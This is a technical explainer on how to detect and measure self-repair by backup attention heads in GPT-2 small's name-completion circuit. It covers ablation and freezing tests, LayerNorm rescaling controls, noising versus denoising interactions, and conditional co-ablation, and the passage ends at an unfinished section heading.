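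Gong and colleagues didn't run the ablation with everything downstream frozen, but they recorded a combined direct effect of 2.52 for the three name movers. Ablating those heads under that freeze should therefore reduce the logit difference from 2.57 almost to zero. When everything downstream was free to respond, it fell only to 2.29, so total self-repair was about 2.24.

The 0.57 for the documented backups is about a quarter of that total, and the 0.90 for the paper's own selection is about 40%. These fractions give a sense of scale, but they can't be added across sets of heads, because one set's contribution depends on which others are free to respond. Even so, most of the repair survives when the documented backups can't respond, so calling them the mechanism that replaces the name movers would overstate the result.

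Freezing all but one kind of component after an ablated head shows how much that kind can repair on its own. Rushing and Nanda froze everything after the head except the LayerNorm scale, then compared the logit with the one they got by freezing the scale too. The change in scale alone recovered a significant part of the drop in the logit. Their experiment used ordinary text and didn't target the backup heads of the name-completion task. To test those heads, an experimenter could freeze all later attention heads and leave the MLPs free, or do the reverse.

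### Interpreting positive and null results

A clear joint loss supports the claim that, on these prompts and with this ablation, part of the remaining preference for "Mary" depends on the change in U's outputs. It doesn't show that every head in U contributed. The change in one head might account for the whole loss, and the change in another might have reduced the preference for "Mary".

A loss can also occur when the heads in U oppose the answer less, without starting to help. McGrath and colleagues describe a toy model in which one component outputs x and another erases it by outputting −x. With x = 1, the total is 0 both before and after ablating x. Freezing the eraser at −1 during the ablation lowers the total to −1, so the formula gives a repair of 1 even though the eraser only ever opposed x. A negative name mover that weakens can produce a positive repair in the same way. The recorded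 direct effects show whether a head was opposing the answer in the intact run.

If freezing all the heads in U together barely weakens the behaviour, and the result is stable across prompts, the model doesn't need the change in their outputs to preserve the behaviour while other components are free to respond. But the heads may still be able to compensate, because another component may have taken over when the experimenter froze them. Helpful and harmful responses within U may also cancel out, which freezing the heads one at a time could reveal. A null result doesn't show that the heads are irrelevant, since a head can become important without changing its output.

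### Patching the response into the intact model

A reverse patch inserts the backup head's output from the ablated run into the intact run. This tests whether the changed output favours the right answer while the primary heads still work. If it does, the logit difference should rise. In the toy model with one backup, the logit difference rises from 1 to 2.

Patching a backup head's changed output into the intact run can reveal a backup that freezing misses. In the toy model with two backups, freezing b₁ alone does not lower the score because b₂ takes over, but patching in b₁'s changed output raises the score by 1.

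A small rise is harder to interpret. In GPT-2 small, the extra support for "Mary" would add to the name movers' normal support, and head 11.10 might respond by suppressing "Mary" more. So the backup's changed output could have little effect in the intact run even if it is essential after the ablation. A large rise doesn't show that the head went from inactive to supporting "Mary" either. Head 10.7 opposes "Mary" less in the ablated run, so patching in its output from that run should also raise the logit difference.

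The experimenter can measure the combined effect of all the responses by reverse-patching every later component at once. This corresponds to the indirect effect as McGrath and colleagues define it, where the original component keeps its normal value and the others take the values they would have after the ablation. However, they measure compensation by adding up changes in direct effects. No one appears to have published reverse patches of the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

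### Finding the input that triggers the response

None of these tests shows how a backup head detects that the name movers are gone. For that, the experimenter has to restore the head's queries, keys and values separately:

1. Save the backup's query at the last position, and its keys and values at all positions, in both the intact and the ablated run.
2. In the ablated run, replace only the query with the one from the intact run. Record how much of the change in the head's attention and direct effect disappears.
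3. Repeat with only the keys restored, and then with only the values.

If restoring the query removes the response, the trigger reaches the head through its query. The query is the most likely route if the experimenter ablated the name movers only at the last position.

Path patching can then narrow the trigger down to one name mover. The experimenter adds the intact output of head 9.9 back to the vector from which the backup computes its query, and leaves the rest of the ablated run alone. GPT-2 small applies LayerNorm to this vector before computing the query, so the experimenter should hold the LayerNorm scale fixed. Otherwise the patch also changes how strongly every other component influences the query. Wang and colleagues used path patching in this way to find the heads that influence the name movers' queries, but didn't publish the same analysis for the backups.

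McDougall and colleagues intervened on the queries of the backup heads. They split the name movers' output into a part along the unembedding vector for the correct name and a part perpendicular to it. They also changed the output of head 10.7, because head 11.10 also responds to it. They passed these changes only to the queries of later heads, with LayerNorm fixed. Removing the part along the correct name's vector made little difference to the direct effects of most backup heads, so these heads seem to respond mainly to something else in the name movers' output.

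The experiment measured what individual heads contributed, not how much of the model's preference for the correct name depended on this route. An experimenter could test that by restoring all the backups' intact queries in the ablated run and measuring the logit difference. If this reduced the logit difference as much as freezing the backups' outputs, the part of their response that preserves the behaviour would run through their queries. There appear to be no published results for this test either.

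## What else could make a head look like a backup?

A later head can gain direct effect after an ablation for reasons that have little to do with replacing the name movers. Some of these can also produce a loss in the freezing test. Experimenters can check for most of them by running a control on the same prompts.

### Rescaling by LayerNorm

LayerNorm divides the final vector by a scale S, the standard deviation of the vector's entries. If an ablation lowers the scale to S′, everything left in the vector counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derived the effect on a logit when no later head or MLP responds. Write x for the final vector, u for the unembedding column of the correct token, and ΔH for the change in the ablated head's output:

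intact logit = (x · u) / S

ablated logit = ((x + ΔH) · u) / S′ = (S/S′) × (intact logit + (ΔH · u) / S)

The last term, (ΔH · u) / S, is the change in the head's direct effect, measured at the intact scale. Subtracting the intact logit gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × intact logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, and ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Without rescaling it would have changed by −0.5, so self-repair is 0.29. Rescaling has restored more than half of the head's direct effect, even though the outputs of every later head and MLP are unchanged.

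Rescaling affects a logit difference less because it multiplies the logits of both names by the same factor, so most of the increase cancels. With a logit difference of 2.5 in place of the logit of 15, the change is 0.05 − 0.51 = −0.46, and rescaling offsets only 0.04 of the loss.

For the name movers, rescaling alone could do even less. Rearranging the formula shows that rescaling repairs (S/S′ − 1) times the logit difference left after the direct effect is removed. The name movers supplied 2.52 of the intact logit difference of 2.57, which leaves 0.05 to amplify, so even an S/S′ of 1.1 would add only 0.005. But rescaling can also amplify the support that other components add after the ablation. If the scale fell by a tenth, rescaling would account for about 0.23 of the ablated model's logit difference of 2.29.

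The sign of a direct effect gives another check. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a scale is always positive, so rescaling can't turn a component that opposes the right answer into one that supports it. Gong and colleagues recorded such a reversal in GPT-2 small. The 133 heads that are neither name movers nor documented backups had a combined direct effect of −0.77 in the intact run and +0.39 in the ablated run, so some of those heads must have changed their outputs.

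LayerNorm can also change those outputs, because it rescales the vector from which each head computes its query. If that vector is shorter without the name movers, a head's query may match the key at "Mary" more strongly without the head detecting that the name movers are missing. Fixing only the final LayerNorm scale would not prevent this.

Gong and colleagues blocked both routes by recording the scale of every LayerNorm in the intact run and reusing those values in the ablated runs. To check the code, they also reused the values in an otherwise intact run, which reproduced the original logits to within 0.001. They then measured how much more damage ablating each head does once the name movers are ablated. With the scales fixed, the documented backups kept 81% of this increase. The average for all other heads fell from about zero to slightly below zero, so rescaling had inflated the importance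 of heads in general.

Two other papers give estimates that look as if they conflict with this one, but the three figures measure different things.

| Study | Intervention | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample ablation of single heads, on ordinary text | About 30% | Repair by the final LayerNorm, as a share of the ablated head's direct effect |
| Gong and colleagues | Zero ablation of the three name movers | About 80% | Growth in the backups' importance that remains with every scale fixed |
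| Ahmad and colleagues | Moving one or two MLP neurons towards or past their values on a prompt with the opposite answer | At most 4.5% | Change in a later neuron's contribution that the final normalisation could explain |

In their introduction, Rushing and Nanda say LayerNorm rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair, but their appendix calculates this figure as a share of direct effect. For each head, they took the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. They divided LayerNorm's repair by that effect on each token and capped the result between 0 and 100%. An average of 30% could mean that rescaling repairs about a third of the effect on most tokens, or that it repairs more than the whole effect on 30% of tokens and almost nothing on the rest. They treat the number as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

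The 4.5% comes from a true-or-false task in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Instead of deleting a neuron's activation, Ahmad and colleagues replaced it with one that favours the opposite answer, and such a replacement doesn't necessarily shorten the vector. In one model, the strongest replacement lengthened it, so normalisation weakened every later component's direct effect by 11%. The researchers say the bound doesn't apply to ablations that delete a component's output, and that these still need a control with fixed scales.

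Gong and colleagues' result is the most relevant to the name-completion circuit, although it concerns the backups' growing importance and not the loss from freezing them.

### The value that replaces the head's output

How often the scale falls depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda compared three types on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, again using the 2% of tokens on which the head had its largest direct effect. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

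They suggest this happens because the output of a head that strongly supports the next token usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the vector. Removing that output shortens the vector. A replacement from an unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way, so it doesn't restore the lost length.

Pythia models run a layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so only the final LayerNorm comes after a head in the last layer, and no backup can exist there. On some tokens, zero-ablating another head in that layer raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head had been supporting it. With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.04, for example, the formula gives a change of 0.60 − 0.52 = +0.08. An experimenter who knew only the total change might wrongly conclude that a backup had overcompensated.

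Zero ablation doesn't always have such an extreme effect. In GPT-2 small, Rushing and Nanda found that it changed the scale much more than the other two ablations did for one head in layer 11, but that all three had similar effects for another head. The experimenter therefore has to measure the scale for the heads used here, which are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.

A less obvious problem is that mean ablation removes more information on some prompts than on others. Ahmad and colleagues compare a component's activation on two prompts with opposite answers. The midpoint between the two activations favours neither answer. The mean over a balanced set of prompts is close to the overall midpoint, but it can be far from the midpoint of a particular pair.

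Suppose the component's average activation is 3.5. On one pair of prompts its activations are 1 and 5, so the average is close to their midpoint of 3 and removes most of the difference. On another pair its activations are 2.4 and 2.6. Replacing 2.4 with 3.5 overshoots 2.6 by 0.9, more than four times the distance between the two activations. The same ablation therefore strongly favours the other answer on the second pair instead of favouring neither.

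Ahmad and colleagues found that, within the natural range, later components respond roughly in proportion to the size of the change. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of compensation in the same head just because they used different replacement values. It helps to record the range of a name mover's direct effect on unmodified prompts and count how often the replacement falls outside it.

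With resample ablation, the size of the change depends on which replacement a prompt happens to receive. Averaging over many replacements evens this out only in the total.

Gong and colleagues checked whether the choice of replacement affects which heads look like backups. They ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by how much more damage ablating each one does once the name movers have been ablated, then compared the ranking with the 2022 list of backups. They measured agreement by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't on the list. An AUC of 1 means that every documented backup ranks above every other head, and a random order would average 0.5.

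| Replacement | AUC |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.941 |
| Average over the prompts | 0.974 |
| Output from a random prompt and position | 0.961 |
| Random values with the same mean and spread | 0.963 |

Pairing each of the eight documented backups with each of the 133 other heads gives 1,064 pairs, and an AUC of 0.941 means that the ranking places the backup higher in about 1,001 of them. Even so, only four of the top eight heads were documented backups. For the random replacements, Gong and colleagues drew one value per head and used it both with and without the name movers.

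All four replacements give similar rankings of the heads, so which heads act as backups doesn't seem to depend on the use of zero ablation. The size of the repair might still depend on it. The comparison doesn't include the loss from freezing the heads, and the extra damage from mean ablation compared with zero ablation could affect different components.

### A general reaction to damage

The backup heads might become more important after any serious damage to the model. The earlier comparisons with random heads show that the backups respond more than most heads do, but not that they respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. To test this, the experimenter has to ablate other heads and check whether the same backups respond.

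Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that do similar damage to the name movers when ablated. They kept the 16 closest matches on three measures: the drop in the logit difference, the change in the model's output probabilities, and the average layer. Then they ranked all remaining heads as before, on new prompts, using each of these sets in place of the name movers.

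The wrong sets recovered the documented backups with an average AUC of 0.40 (standard deviation 0.13 between sets), compared with 0.94 for the name movers on the same prompts. Since 0.40 is slightly worse than a random order, damage of this size doesn't by itself make the documented backups important.

Other comparisons point the same way:

| Ablated heads | Loss in logit difference | AUC |
|---|---|---|
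| Three name movers | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Random heads with a similar loss | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Other heads from the same layers | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Heads that influence the name movers' queries | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| Induction heads | 1.34 | 0.36 |

Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In this circuit, they help detect that a name has occurred twice. Ablating them hurts the model almost five times as much as ablating the name movers, but it doesn't distinguish the backups from other heads. Ablating the heads that influence the name movers' queries does distinguish them to some extent, which is unsurprising because the name movers depend on those heads.

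Adding unrelated heads to the set of name movers also lowered the ranking's AUC, from 0.92 with one extra head to 0.74 with four. An experimenter who includes too many heads in the primary set may therefore miss backups that they would find with a smaller set.

Gong and colleagues matched the average layer of the 16 wrong sets, but not the layer of each head. Heads in layers 7, 10 and 11 have the same average layer as heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, but a backup in layer 10 could respond only to the one in layer 7. The control with heads from the same layers avoids this problem, but it does less than a third of the damage.

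A stricter control would meet both conditions. Without the name movers and the documented backups, layer 9 has 28 possible pairs of heads and layer 10 has seven single heads. Combining them gives 196 sets of three, few enough to test them all. The experimenter could keep the sets whose damage is closest to that of the name movers, then freeze the documented backups after ablating each one. If the loss were again near 0.57, the freezing result would be weak evidence that the backups replace name movers.

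Even with the damage matched, the backups may react to the size and position of the change in the residual stream, regardless of the information it removes. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this idea in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, using a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba layers, which process a sequence step by step while updating an internal state.

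Mean ablation is equivalent to adding the difference between a block's average output and its actual output to the residual stream. For every ablation, Kousar and Zia also ran a control that added the same vector with its entries shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length and is added at the same place, but it is unrelated to what the block computed. They applied each shuffle to all images and averaged the results over ten shuffles, because the results differed noticeably between shuffles.

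In the smallest MambaVision model, the control lowered accuracy almost exactly as much as the ablation did. Averaged over blocks, the difference in accuracy was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. The method did detect a difference in two image models that use only attention, where removing the real output lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control in one model and up to 1.0 in the other. Part of this contrast arises because removing a single block from MambaVision lowers accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on average.

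Removing all Mamba blocks together, or all attention blocks together, did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single ablations added together, far more than the shuffled controls did. Kousar and Zia conclude that blocks of the same type compensate for one another and that this depends on what they compute. For neighbouring pairs of blocks, however, controls that kept the two changes aligned with each other reproduced most of the extra damage. Extra damage from a joint ablation is therefore weaker evidence of compensation than it appears, unless the experimenter runs such a control.

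These experiments used image models and removed whole blocks rather than heads, so their numbers can't be applied to GPT-2 small. The same control is easy to run on GPT-2 small, though. The experimenter takes the change that ablation makes to each name mover's output, shuffles its 768 entries, adds the result to the head's intact output, and records whether the backups respond. There appear to be no published results of this control for the name-completion circuit.

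Real ablation tends to shorten the residual vector because the missing output pointed in a similar direction. A shuffled change of the same length usually has no such alignment, so it may lengthen the vector instead. The experimenter should hold the LayerNorm scales fixed in both runs so that the comparison doesn't mix the effect of rescaling with the effect of lost information. Shuffling can also move large values into entries that are normally small. To check for this, Kousar and Zia kept each entry in place and reversed the signs of a random half, though this control is weaker because the other half still matches the real ablation.

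### Pathways that the patch creates

A patch can change a model's behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. The best-known case concerns subspace patching, in which the experimenter copies only one direction of an activation from another run and leaves the rest alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is +1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later component uses it. The second would strongly affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is zero on every ordinary prompt. The activation is therefore (1, 0) in the "Mary" run and (−1, 0) in the "John" run.

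The experimenter patches the diagonal direction, in which both numbers rise together, from the "Mary" run into the "John" run. The two activations differ by √2 along this direction, so the patch adds √2 × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (1, 1), and (−1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it never takes on ordinary prompts, and the output changes. The diagonal direction therefore seems to carry the name, although the model never used it for that. Patching the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

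In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the conclusion. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations most researchers would accept. They attribute the examples found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. They don't challenge the arithmetic of the toy case, but the two groups disagree about how often successful patches in real models work this way and whether that makes an explanation wrong.

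The freezing test is less likely to work through an unused route because it copies a head's complete output from an intact run on the same prompt, so it can't separate two parts of that output that always occur together. The experimenter also chooses the heads before patching them, whereas methods that search for the most effective direction are more likely to find one that works through an unused route. McDougall and colleagues did patch directions when they split the name movers' output in two, but they used the model's weights to fix that split in advance. Ahmad and colleagues also chose their directions from the weights alone, before running any intervention.

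Copying whole outputs only partly solves the problem. Each frozen output is normal for its head, but the model doesn't normally combine it with missing name movers and later heads that have already changed. Suppose two later heads add +1 and −1 to the logit difference, and after the ablation they add +2 and −2. Their changes cancel, so together they preserve none of the logit difference. Freezing the first head at +1 still lowers the logit difference by 1, which makes that head look like a backup. Freezing both heads leaves the logit difference unchanged and reveals the mistake, but only if the experimenter thinks to include the second head.

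### Averages that hide differences between prompts

Very different behaviour can produce the same average loss. If the average loss is 0.57, the backups might preserve about that much on every prompt, or twice that much on half of the prompts and nothing on the others. Head 10.10 might also compensate for some names and head 10.6 for others.

Rushing and Nanda found this last pattern among MLP neurons. They ablated a head in Pythia-160M and, for each of the tokens where self-repair was largest, listed the ten neurons in the last MLP that contributed most to the repair. No neuron was on the list for more than 16% of these tokens, so the MLP's repair came from different neurons on different prompts. Many of these neurons lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation.

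Rushing and Nanda ablated an attention head in Pythia-410M that had substantial direct effects, but those effects barely predicted how much the logit changed. For such a head, an average rate of repair would not describe what happens on a typical prompt.

The ± values that Gong and colleagues report for the freezing experiments measure variation between sample averages, not between individual prompts. If each sample contained 96 independent prompts, a standard deviation of 0.09 between averages would correspond to about 0.09 × √96 = 0.88 between prompts, which is larger than the average loss of 0.57. If the losses also followed a normal distribution, freezing the backups would make no difference or even help on about a quarter of the prompts. Four samples are too few to make this estimate reliable, but the per-prompt losses would be easy to publish.

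Averaging can also mislead when all prompts share a form. Because the recipient always comes first in Gong and colleagues' main template, a head that promotes whichever name comes first would promote "Mary" on every prompt and look like a backup name mover. Reversing the opening to "John and Mary" would reveal this, because the head would then promote "John". The 2022 list is less vulnerable to this problem because Wang and colleagues used both orders. Gong and colleagues also tried two other sentence forms, for which their ranking gave AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92. That agreement across wordings is reassuring, but testing this alternative requires changing the order of the names.

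Measuring repair as a percentage of a head's direct effect can also mislead when that effect is small. If a name mover has a direct effect of 0.01 on some prompt and the repair is 0.2, the percentage is 2,000%, and a few such prompts can dominate the average. Rushing and Nanda dropped most tokens and capped the percentages for the rest, which makes their 30% hard to interpret. Dividing the total repair by the total direct effect avoids these extreme values, and plotting repair against direct effect for every prompt shows the variation that a single number leaves out.

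An average near zero can mislead in the opposite direction, because a small sample can miss a real loss. Kousar and Zia therefore decided before their main runs to treat differences within 0.10 percentage points as negligible, and they claimed equivalence only where the whole 90% interval fell inside that margin. An experimenter who wants to claim that a head's response doesn't matter could set a similar margin for the freezing loss. The interval should come from resampling prompts, keeping the runs on the same prompt together.

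### Controls to run

- Repeat the ablation and the freezing test with every LayerNorm scale fixed at its intact value.
- Use zero, mean and resample ablation on the same prompts, keep each replacement the same in the runs being compared, and count how often it falls outside the head's normal range.
- Ablate other heads from the same layers that do similar damage, then freeze the same candidate backups.
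- Add shuffled versions of the change that ablation makes, with the LayerNorm scales fixed.
- Patch complete head outputs. If only one direction is of interest, choose it before seeing what the patch does.
- Choose candidate heads on one set of prompts and test them on another, with the names in both orders, and report the loss for each prompt.

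## Why does patching the intact model miss backup heads, and how can they be found?

The freezing test needs a list of candidate backup heads. Researchers usually look for important heads by ablating or patching them one at a time in an otherwise intact model, but this can miss heads that matter only after other heads are ablated.

Suppose the model prefers "Mary" if head A or head B supplies the name, and both normally do. The two heads then act as an OR gate. Ablating either one alone leaves the preference intact because the other still supplies the name, and only ablating both removes it. An experimenter who tests one head at a time would conclude that neither matters.

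GPT-2 small partly fits this description. When Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers and the eight documented backups one at a time, the drops in logit difference added up to 0.67. Ablating all eleven together lowered it by 1.30, almost twice as much. For random sets of eleven heads, the two figures were about equal.

### What noising and denoising detect

Heimersheim and Nanda contrast the OR gate with an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Suppose A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. In the AND gate, noising A lowers the output from 1 to 0, which shows that A matters, but denoising A does nothing because B is still 0. In the OR gate, noising A does nothing because B is still 1, but denoising A raises the output from 0 to 1.

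In a transformer, AND gates can arise where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates where heads do the same job in parallel. Experimenters who use only noising or only denoising will therefore tend to miss one of these arrangements. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study AND, OR and ADDER gates in *Rethinking circuit completeness in language models*. According to Gong and colleagues, this work combines noising with denoising to recover redundant paths that standard methods leave out.

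Heimersheim and Nanda think that noising can usually still detect a primary head, because backups tend to replace only part of its contribution. They cite an estimate from *The Hydra Effect* that backups replace 70% of the effect, which would leave 30% to measure. The name movers are harder to detect this way, because ablating them caused a loss of only about 11% of their combined direct effect. Detecting a primary head also doesn't help the experimenter find its backups.

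### The interaction term

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* to explain why denoising and noising give different results. Denoising measures a head's pure indirect effect, which is what the head contributes while everything that bypasses it stays as it was on the corrupted prompt. Noising measures the pure indirect effect plus an interaction term, which reflects how much the head's contribution depends on the rest of the model. They call this sum the natural indirect effect. Some earlier work uses that name for what denoising measures, so it is safer to check which run a paper patched.

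The calculation needs four runs. With m for the logit difference:

denoising effect = m(denoised) − m(corrupted)

noising effect = m(clean) − m(noised)

interaction = m(clean) − m(denoised) − m(noised) + m(corrupted)

The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. The table applies this formula to small models, using each model's output in place of m.

| Component under test | Clean | Noised | Denoised | Corrupted | Interaction |
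|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, where the output is A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A, where the output is A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| A, where the output is A plus B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, where B is active only if A fails | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR gate, A has a pure indirect effect of 1 and an interaction of −1. The negative interaction cancels the pure indirect effect, so the noising effect is 0 and noising does not detect the head.

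The last row describes a fully dormant backup. B outputs 0 on the clean prompt because A is working, and 0 on the corrupted prompt because that prompt doesn't contain the information B would copy. Patching B in either direction replaces 0 with 0, so noising, denoising and the interaction all miss it. Denoising reveals a redundant head only if the head already produces useful output in the clean run. Testing A in the same model gives an interaction of −1, as in the OR gate. This shows that something compensates for A, but not which component does.

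Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive what controls the size of the interaction:

interaction = δ(head)ᵀ · H · δ(rest)

δ(head) is the difference between the head's outputs on the two prompts, and δ(rest) is the same difference for everything that reaches the later layers without passing through the head. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the head's output is the same on both prompts, as it is for the dormant backup, or if the later layers respond linearly throughout that region, which makes H zero.

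The choice of corrupted prompt therefore affects how much noising and denoising disagree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads of GPT-2 small by each measure on the name-completion task. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.919. When it used three different names, so that no name was repeated, the correlation fell to 0.509. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three-name prompts was 0.15.

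The two rankings agree when the prompts are very similar, but patching misses the heads that detect the repeated name if the prompts keep it. Noising with swapped names would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26. With three different names, induction head 5.5 ranks second.

Some benchmarks for circuit discovery hardly test this problem. They use Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the true circuit. In 99 of 129 such transformers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component they patched. Success on these models is therefore weak evidence that a method can find backups in a trained language model.

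### What the interaction hides in GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three different names in each corrupted prompt. Name mover 9.9 had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, 2.58, but an interaction of −2.28 reduced its noising effect to 0.29, which ranked 12th. Name mover 9.6 ranked second by denoising, with an effect of 1.09, but 142nd by noising, with an effect of −0.47. Noising that head alone raised the logit difference, so an experimenter who relied on noising would have classed one of the circuit's main heads as harmful.

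The next table gives their results for the eight documented backup heads. The last column shows how much a head's noising effect grows after the three name movers are ablated.

| Backup head | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction | Growth without the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| 9.7 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 10.1 | 0.26 | 0.11 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
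| 10.2 | 0.13 | 0.05 | −0.07 | 0.26 |
| 10.6 | 0.31 | 0.18 | −0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10.10 | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 | −0.02 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 11.9 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Wang and colleagues described heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 as behaving much like name movers. All four have a negative interaction. They rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising, so negative interaction hides them from the usual ranking.

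A negative interaction doesn't show that a head is a backup for the name movers. Ablating the name movers leaves three of these four heads about as important as before, while 11.2 has almost no interaction and gains the most importance. The interaction measures how a head's effect depends on everything else that differs between the two prompts, of which the name movers are only a part. This result doesn't contradict the rise in direct effect that Wang and colleagues found, because noising also counts how later components respond.

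In the OR gate, A has an interaction of −1 with the rest of the model, but ablating B increases the effect of ablating A from 0 to 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this change of +1 a cross-interaction. Redundant heads can therefore have a negative interaction and a positive cross-interaction, so the signs are easy to confuse.

Ranking heads by denoising alone would fix one mistake but underrate other important heads. Induction head 5.5, for example, has a noising effect of 1.08 but a denoising effect of only 0.02. It works as part of an AND gate with the other heads that help detect a repeated name, so restoring it alone in a corrupted run achieves little because those heads still have no repetition to detect.

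### Conditional co-ablation

To find the backups for a particular set of heads, the experimenter can measure each candidate's importance with those heads present and again with them ablated. Gong and colleagues call their version of this comparison conditional co-ablation. For a primary set S it works as follows:

1. Run the intact model and save the logits of all tokens at the last position.
2. Ablate one candidate head and record how much each logit changes. Repeat for every candidate.
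3. Ablate all the heads in S together and save the new logits.
4. With S still ablated, ablate one candidate as well and record how much each logit changes from step 3. Repeat for every candidate.
5. Summarise each set of logit changes as a single number, subtract the candidate's number in step 2 from its number in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

Written as a formula, with E for the size of a set of logit changes:

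score(u given S) = E(effect of ablating u, with S ablated) − E(effect of ablating u, with S present)

A head that matters equally in both conditions gets a score of zero, however important it is. A backup should get a positive score.

To calculate E, the experimenter takes the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and averages over prompts:

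E(v) = average over prompts of Σ p(token) × (v(token) − v̄)²

where v̄ is the weighted mean of the changes. Suppose the vocabulary contained only "Mary" and "John", each with a probability of 0.5. If ablation changes the logit of "Mary" by 1 and leaves "John" alone, the mean change is 0.5 and E is 0.25. If it changes both logits by 1, E is zero, which is appropriate because the probabilities stay the same. The weighting improves the results somewhat, but most of the benefit comes from comparing the two conditions. Plain squared changes gave an AUC of 0.905 for the documented backups, compared with 0.941 for the full score.

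The score doesn't require the experimenter to know the right answer. It takes two evaluations for each of the 141 candidates, plus one with only the name movers ablated, for a total of 283 excluding the intact run. With 48 prompts, this took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small on one GPU. Even 16 prompts gave an AUC of 0.931.

The change in a candidate's effect is the sum of all its interactions with the primary heads. With three name movers, there are seven interactions: one with each name mover, one with each pair and one with all three. These can have opposite signs, so a head that interacts strongly with individual name movers can still have a small total. Measuring only the interactions with individual name movers would take 567 evaluations and gave a slightly lower AUC of 0.927.

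### Why importance in the intact model is not enough

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups look exactly like irrelevant components as long as the primary heads are working. The proof uses the earlier toy model in which a backup b always outputs 1 and a later step uses it only if the primary a is missing:

score = a + (1 − a) × b

Now add a component n that also outputs 1 but that no later step reads. In the intact model, a is 1, and b and n are identical in three respects:

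- Both output 1.
- Ablating either one leaves the score at 1.
- A small change in either one has no effect. The derivative of the score with respect to b is 1 − a, which is zero, and the derivative with respect to n is zero as well.

Any method that rates components from these three measurements must rate b and n equally. Once a is ablated, ablating b lowers the score from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect. Comparing the effects of ablation with and without a therefore distinguishes b from n.

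The proof shows only that such a case can exist, and the documented backups are not fully dormant. The proof also does not rule out methods that compare heads with one another or use knowledge of the task.

Gradient-based methods need less compute than ablation but also miss backup heads. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates the effect of ablating every head at once by multiplying each head's output by the gradient of the logit difference. In the toy model, that gradient is zero for the backup. AtP*, a refinement by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), repeats the gradient calculation once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. This keeps a later layer's response from cancelling a head's direct effect, but it can't show how important a head would be if the primary heads were missing.

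Gong and colleagues applied three methods to the intact model and to the model without the name movers, then took the difference between the two sets of results. The figures are AUCs for the eight documented backup heads.

| Method | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| AtP | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP* | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

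The choice of method matters much less than whether importance is measured before the ablation, after it, or as the difference between the two. Measuring importance only after the ablation helps less than taking the difference, because heads that were important all along still rank high. The difference in AtP* scores is almost as accurate as conditional co-ablation and takes far fewer runs, but the gradient methods require the user to specify which two names to compare.

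Gradients can also overstate the importance of redundant components. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small four-layer transformers to sort numbers and ranked their heads and MLPs by the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Ablating some components with large gradients one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.1 percentage points, but ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that ratio divides the joint drop in accuracy by the average drop for one component. Dividing by the sum of the individual drops would give a smaller number.

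### Signals in the intact model that do find the backups

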